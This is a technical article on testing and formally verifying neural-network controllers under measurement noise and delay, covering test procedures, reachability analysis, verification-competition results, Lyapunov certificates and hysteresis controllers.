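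Slow drift in the measurement error does not harm an abrupt policy that always moves at full speed. The error can reverse the policy's decision only if it changes by more than vΔt between two samples, where v is the speed and Δt is the sampling time. At speed 1 and a sampling time of 0.05, the change must exceed 0.05. If the error changes more slowly, the system moves away from the switching point faster than the drift can move that point toward it. Slow drift can reverse a shallow policy's decision, because the system moves more slowly than the drift near the policy's critical point.

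Delay increases the overlap that a hysteresis controller needs. The earlier condition for a delay of one sampling time extends to any longer delay d between a measurement and its effect on the motion:

w ≥ 2ε + vd.

With noise of 0.1, a speed of 1 and a delay of 0.15 seconds, the overlap must be 0.35 wide instead of 0.2. Delay also makes stopping less accurate. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, the guarantee for the cart that had to stop at y = 0 would weaken from 0.15 to 0.25.

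The effect of lost measurements depends on how the software handles them. If it repeats the last action, the gap acts like a longer sampling time. This helps the system leave a critical point, but a vehicle at speed 1 that loses ten measurements in a row travels half a unit without new information. If the software substitutes zero, the abrupt steering rule turns left at every lost measurement. A vehicle at y = −0.3 that loses 30% of its measurements this way would move right at an average sideways speed of 0.4 instead of 1. With hysteresis, a false zero lies inside the overlap and does not change q.

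Different sensors may or may not share the same error. In the 2024 simulations, a position error shifts the overhead image by the same amount, but a camera mounted on the vehicle would show the obstacle's true relative position even when the position measurement was wrong. De Priester and colleagues also do not study blurred or wrongly rotated images. Before applying their results to a vehicle with a camera, a tester would have to simulate image and position errors separately.

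Recordings from the actual sensor are the best basis for such tests. If the tester also records an accurate reference position, the difference between it and the measurements is a real error signal, with bias, drift and gaps in realistic proportions. A simulation can replay this signal from many starts. Varying the starting time is important because one recording may contain only a few seconds of harmful errors.

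### A test procedure

For a controller that has to choose between two directions, a reasonable test could proceed as follows.

1. Fix the model, the sampling time that the real system will use, the arrival tolerance and the time limit before looking at any results.
2. Train about ten networks with different random seeds.
3. Search each network for critical states, then confirm them with pairs of noise-free runs at the real sampling time. The search has to be separate for each network, because the critical states can move.
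4. Place a line of closely spaced starts across each critical set, for example 41 starts between −0.2 and 0.2. For a controller with memory, use every stored value at each start. Draw a second set of starts at random from the expected conditions of use.
5. Run every start without noise, and then with constant errors of both signs, alternating errors of both phases, errors that reverse every 0.1 seconds, coin-toss errors and independent uniform errors. Add recorded sensor errors and a learned adversary if they are available.
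6. Repeat this for several values of ε and Δt.
7. Give every controller in the comparison the same starts and the same errors.
8. For each run, record arrival, collision, arrival time, final distance from the target and number of switches.

For a simple task, these tests take a moderate amount of computation. Five noise magnitudes, four sampling times and the seven noisy signals make 140 combinations, and the noise-free runs at each sampling time add four. Testing ten networks from 41 starts across one critical point then takes 59,040 runs of 4 seconds each. With sampling times of 0.01, 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1 seconds, that is about 10 million steps, twice as many as were used to train one policy in the 2024 paper.

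The sweep over ε and Δt also checks the test itself. With noise magnitudes ε of 0.0125, 0.025, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, an abrupt memoryless policy at speed 1 should first fail under alternating errors at ε = 0.0125 when Δt is 0.01, and at ε = Δt when Δt is 0.025, 0.05 or 0.1. If the results differ, the policy may not be abrupt, or the simulation may apply the errors at the wrong moment.

Pairing the runs by giving both controllers the same noise signal, as the 2022 and 2024 simulations do, makes a comparison more sensitive. The informative pairs are those in which exactly one controller fails. Suppose that in 300 independent pairs, the ordinary policy alone fails seven times and the hysteresis controller alone never does. If both were equally likely to be the one that fails, the probability of the ordinary policy failing in all seven of those pairs would be 1/128, or less than 1%. However, an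 alternating signal is close to the worst case for a memoryless policy but may be mild for a controller with a timer, so the hysteresis controller also needs signals designed to exploit its own boundaries.

For randomly drawn starts, the results for each signal should include the number of runs, the number of failures and an exact confidence interval for the failure rate. For example, three failures in 100 runs give a two-sided 95% interval from 0.6% to 8.5%. For the line of starts across a critical set, the width of the failing strip is more informative than a percentage, because the strip's width does not change when the tester extends the range of starts.

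## Formal verification of closed loops with neural controllers

Tests check finitely many noise signals, but any noise bound permits infinitely many. Formal verification covers all of them by tracking sets of states instead of single runs. At each sample, a program computes a set that contains every state the closed loop could have reached. If this set never touches the obstacle, no permitted noise signal can cause a collision.

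### One reachability step, worked by hand

Reachability analysis starts with a box of possible states and repeats four operations at every sample:

1. Widen the box by ε in each coordinate. The widened box contains every measurement the controller could receive.
2. Calculate lower and upper limits for the network's output over the widened box.
3. Move every state in the original box for a time Δt, using every action between those limits.
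4. Enclose the results in a new box.

A verifier computes the output limits layer by layer. If inputs a and b both lie between 0 and 1, a unit that computes 2a − b has a value between −1 and 2. These limits always contain the true value but can be too wide. Suppose two units both compute a, and a third subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a calculation that treats the two units as independent allows anything from −1 to 1.

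The policy u = sign(x + m) shows what happens near a critical point. Suppose the speed is 1, the sampling time is 0.05 and x starts between −0.01 and 0.01. If the measurement error m is at most 0.1 in absolute value, the measurement x + m lies between −0.11 and 0.11, so both actions, −1 and 1, are possible. A program that keeps only these two limits also allows every speed in between, so it computes a new interval from −0.06 to 0.06. A program that keeps the two actions separate computes two short intervals, one around −0.05 and one around 0.05.

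The table continues this calculation. Each short interval is 0.02 wide, and the last two columns give their centres.

| Samples | Single interval, ε = 0.1 or 0.02 | Separate actions, ε = 0.1 | Separate actions, ε = 0.02 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −0.06 to 0.06 | ±0.05 | ±0.05 |
| 2 | −0.11 to 0.11 | 0, ±0.1 | ±0.1 |
| 3 | −0.16 to 0.16 | ±0.05, ±0.15 | ±0.15 |
| 10 | −0.51 to 0.51 | 0, ±0.1, …, ±0.5 | ±0.5 |

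Suppose we want to verify that the system is at least 0.4 from the critical point after ten samples. This is false for ε = 0.1 but true for ε = 0.02, which is below the 0.025 needed to hold the system in place. The single interval is the same in both cases and includes zero, so the program that uses it returns "not verified" both times. Only the program that keeps the actions separate can prove the claim for ε = 0.02.

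Dividing the starting interval into smaller pieces does not help the first program, because even if the system starts exactly at zero, an error of 0.02 can give the measurement either sign. The problem disappears away from the critical point. If the system starts between 0.15 and 0.17, for example, errors of 0.1 cannot change the measurement's sign, and the set moves outwards in one piece.

For a continuous policy, the wide interval near a critical point is often realistic, because the action can take every value between the extremes, including zero. A failure to verify is then more likely to reflect a real weakness.

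### Bounding a single action

A program that stops after the second operation has proved something about only one measurement. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) uses such bounds to change how a trained DQN controller picks its action. For each action, the controller calculates a lower bound on the Q-value over all states that could have produced the measurement. It then takes the action with the highest lower bound, and a certificate gives the guaranteed quality of that choice.

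This guarantee does not cover the whole run, and near a critical point it may not change the policy. Suppose moving in the positive direction has value x and moving in the negative direction has value −x. At a measurement y with error at most ε, the lower bounds on these values are y − ε and −y − ε. The first is larger whenever y is positive, so a controller that picks the action with the larger lower bound still reverses at y = 0 and can still chatter.

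An earlier paper on the same defence, *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), tests it on balancing a pole on a cart for up to 200 steps. Uniform noise with σ = 0.25 reduced an ordinary DQN controller's score from 199 to 141, and the defence raised it to 180. This improvement is experimental and not certified, because the defence assumed errors of at most 0.05, much smaller than the noise in the test.

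Zhang and colleagues also certify single actions. For four Atari games, they report how often they could prove that no error of up to 1/255 in each pixel changes the action. They consider it impossible to certify the reward for a whole run in most reinforcement-learning tasks, because the environments are too complex.

### Guarantees for a finite run

A finite-time guarantee requires repeating all four operations up to the time horizon. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Everett, Habibi and How, 2021) includes measurement noise throughout this calculation. The method divides the starting set into smaller pieces and uses linear programming, which finds the best value of a linear expression under linear constraints. Its sets were ten times tighter than those of an earlier method and took half the computing time. The paper also applies the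 method to a quadrotor with noise. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) extends the approach to nonlinear systems, including those with polynomial dynamics.

Boxes and similar shapes gain excess volume at every step. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, avoid this by calculating a value V(x, t) for each state x and time t. Let l(x) be the distance from x to the obstacle, negative inside it. V(x, t) is the smallest value l reaches between time t and the end of the run under the worst permitted errors. They calculate V backwards from the end of the run, and every starting state with a positive V is safe.

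If the controller is simple enough for an exact calculation, this method also returns the error signal that causes a collision, so a designer knows that the failure is real. For a complicated network, Lin and colleagues replace the exact set of actions at each state with a box that contains it. The box can make V too low but never too high, so a safe verdict remains valid, but an unsafe one may be a false alarm. They demonstrate the approach on a taxiing aircraft and on a rover with a neural controller.

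In their continuous-time model, noise of any size can hold the system in place under the abrupt policy. A verifier for that model would correctly reject the policy at ε = 0.02, although it is safe with a sampling interval of 0.05.

### The 2026 verification competition

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly comparison of tools for verifying neural controllers in closed loop. Four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) attempted up to 12 benchmarks. The possible verdicts are verified, falsified and unknown. The table shows four benchmarks, one with two controllers.

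| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden layers | Horizon | Results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot and obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 2 of 64 units | 6 s, 30 samples | CROWN-Reach verified in 135 s, CORA in 412 s; JuliaReach could not verify |
| Robot and obstacle, set-based training | 4 | 2 of 64 units | 6 s, 30 samples | CORA verified in 2.3 s, JuliaReach in 7.6 s, CROWN-Reach in 22 s, immrax in 33 s |
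| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 of 64 units | 5 s, 50 samples | CORA verified in 33 s, CROWN-Reach in 58 min; JuliaReach unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 of 256 units | 40 s, 40 samples | CORA and JuliaReach unknown |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | not stated | 10 s, 500 samples | CORA verified in 227 s from a starting box 40% as wide in each dimension |

In the docking task, CORA's simulations looked stable, but its reachable set grew uncontrollably. JuliaReach could verify this task only with the range of starting velocities halved, and the quadrotor only from a starting box 100 times narrower in each direction. An "unknown" result in these cases probably reflects a limit of the method rather than a bad controller. The 2021 tutorial *Neural Network Verification in Control* listed such over-wide bounds among the field's open problems.

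The verdicts have hardly changed since the previous year, when Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) reported results for the same 12 benchmarks in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*. The main improvement was in speed. For example, JuliaReach's time on a double pendulum fell from 40 to 14 minutes.

The robot benchmark is the closest to the vehicle problem. Its controllers come from reinforcement learning, and the obstacle lies on the straight line from the starting box to the goal. Set-based training uses a set of possible states in each update instead of a single state. This made the controller about 180 times faster to verify with CORA.

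Because the network is continuous, Lamport's argument about the driver and the tree applies here too. The successful proofs therefore imply that the robot passes the obstacle on the same side from every start in the box. The robot always starts with the same heading, which may make one side easier. The benchmark includes a choice of routes, but the verified starting box contains no critical point between them.

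None of the 12 benchmarks adds noise to the measurements. Noise would make verification much harder, because dividing the starting box would lose most of its benefit. CROWN-Reach divided the robot's starting box, 0.2 wide in both position coordinates, into 640 pieces, each 0.005 by 0.0125. With noise of up to ±0.1 in each coordinate, the box of possible measurements for each piece would be 0.205 by 0.2125, larger than the original starting box. The noise would widen the box again at every sample.

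### Certificates for all future time

A certificate can prove a property for all future time without computing the system's behavior step by step. A Lyapunov certificate is a Lyapunov function that a program has checked over a whole region. A barrier certificate proves only that the system cannot leave a safe region, so a vehicle could still get stuck in front of an obstacle.

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, train the controller and V together. Their condition is

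V(xₖ₊₁) ≤ (1 − κ)V(xₖ),

where κ is a positive constant. It must hold at every state in a region S, which consists of the states in a chosen box where V is below a threshold ρ. Runs must also stay in the box. During training, a cheap search looks for states that violate the condition, and the program then adjusts the networks. Afterwards, a verifier called α,β-CROWN bounds the condition over the whole box. If the bounds are too wide, it divides the box and tries again on the smaller pieces.

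The verifier does not have to check states where V is at least ρ, so the certified region can be larger than in earlier methods. Yang and colleagues give the example xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + 0.1uₖ in two dimensions, with u = −x and V equal to the squared distance from the target. Their method certifies the square from −1 to 1 in both coordinates, while earlier methods certify only the largest circle inside it, which has 21% less area.

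The main advance is output feedback, where sensors do not measure the full state and a second network, the observer, estimates the rest. The certificate must then cover both the state and the estimation error. Verification took 94 seconds for a pendulum whose sensor measures only the angle, and 8.9 hours in eight dimensions for a quadrotor that measures distances along six lidar rays.

These results do not cover measurement noise, because Yang and colleagues assume that only the initial conditions are uncertain and that the state exactly determines every sensor reading. Noise would require a weaker condition near the target. In a one-dimensional version of their example, a measurement error m with |m| ≤ ε gives xₖ₊₁ = 0.9xₖ − 0.1m. The distance from the target is certain to shrink only while it is greater than ε, so a certificate can guarantee that the system gets close to the target, but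 not that it converges to it.

Three papers from 2026 extend certificates in other directions, all with controllers that receive the true state rather than a noisy measurement of it. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* covers bounded disturbances to the motion and describes verification over all of them as much more demanding. In *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data*, the solver dReal confirmed the Lyapunov conditions over a stated region for a neural controller that levitates an iron ball, a system with three state variables. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* trains controllers and certificates together for known discrete-time systems.

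Some barrier methods include measurement error. Lin and colleagues describe measurement-robust barrier functions, which strengthen the usual condition enough to cover every state consistent with the measurement. Such a function may not exist if the error bound is too large.

Near a critical point, the search for a Lyapunov certificate can fail because none exists. On the circle, a continuous memoryless policy has a second stopping point, and no certified region can include that point or, with noise of ε, any start within ε of it. Such a policy can have only local asymptotic stability, as *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) defines it.

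### Verifying a controller with hysteresis

Hysteresis requires the program to keep a separate set of states for each value of q. Suppose the overlap runs from −0.125 to 0.125, noise is at most 0.1 in absolute value, and a switch takes effect immediately. The system starts between −0.04 and −0.02 with the policy that moves it in the positive direction. Its measurement lies between −0.14 and 0.08, so the controller may or may not switch, and the program has to follow both possibilities:

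- If q stays the same, the next position is between 0.01 and 0.03.
- If q changes, it is between −0.09 and −0.07.

Neither set can trigger another switch, and both keep moving outwards. After ten samples, one lies between 0.46 and 0.48 and the other between −0.54 and −0.52. The proof succeeds because the program keeps track of which policy belongs to which set. If it merged the two sets and discarded q, it would again get one interval that grows in both directions.

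For HyRL on the circle, a certificate could be fairly simple. Let V be the remaining distance in the active direction: θ for the clockwise policy and 2π − θ for the counterclockwise one. The clockwise policy stays active up to a measured angle of 1.13π. With noise of at most ε radians on the angle, the true angle is therefore at least 1.13π − ε when the controller switches. At that moment, V falls by at least

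0.26π − 2ε,

which is the overlap width minus 2ε. For ε = 0.1, V falls by at least 0.62 radians. It remains to show that each network pushes the point in its own direction for every measured angle in its region, except close to the target. That requires only output bounds over two arcs.

No published verification appears to cover a learned controller with hysteresis under measurement noise, even one as small as this example. De Priester and colleagues' evidence for HyRL comes from simulations. MultiHyRL would be much harder to verify. With ten obstacles, q and λ have 20 combinations, and the input image alone has 4,096 pixels, while the largest controller in the 2026 competition has 12 inputs.

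The closest match is *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019), which verifies networks that advise an aircraft to turn left or right, or to climb or descend. The networks approximate tables computed by dynamic programming, which uses a model to find the best action in every state. The turning system has 40 networks, each with five hidden layers of 25 units. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network is active. Because the system stores the previous advice and the reward penalises reversals, the design includes a form of hysteresis.

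Julian and Kochenderfer account for sensor error by widening each small cell of states by the size of the error. In one analysis they could not verify safety, because left and right advice could alternate until the aircraft came too close, but they report that the method can prove safety in some cases with delay or sensor error. The penalty on reversals determines how far the two regions overlap, rather than the sensor error, so the design does not guarantee an overlap wider than 2ε.

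Delay can cause a similar failure. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019) reports losing its safety guarantee when the pilot might react up to three seconds late. For example, an aircraft just below another receives advice to descend but keeps climbing. Once it is above the other aircraft, the system advises it to climb, but the pilot may only then start following the old advice to descend.

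### What a proof depends on

A proof applies only to the model, noise bound and starting region it assumes. In the aircraft benchmark of the 2026 competition, the result depended on the model of the pilot. With an initial vertical speed of −22.5 ft/s, CORA verified the controller when the pilot always chose the middle of the permitted accelerations, but found a violation when the pilot always chose the worst one.

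How a tool models sampling can also reverse the verification result. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verified a pendulum controller that updates its action every 0.05 seconds. The tool immrax instead models the updates as continuous, and in that model a run from one corner of the box of starting states violated the requirement.

The guarantee applies only if the noise in every sensor reading stays within the assumed bound ε. A designer can choose a larger ε to cover rare errors, but the reachable sets then grow and the proof may fail.

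The verification program can itself contain mistakes. Yang and colleagues found that an earlier study's code for verifying a simplified aircraft missed parts of the box it was supposed to check.

Rounding errors can also change a controller's output. In ordinary computer arithmetic, 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.2 gives about −3 × 10⁻¹⁷ instead of zero, which is enough to reverse the policy u = sign(x + m). Sound interval arithmetic avoids this by keeping a lower bound, rounded down, and an upper bound, rounded up, for every number. JuliaReach uses it to calculate how the controlled system moves. JuliaReach and CORA also recheck violations with sets, because an ordinary simulation can be wrong about a run that only just crosses a limit.
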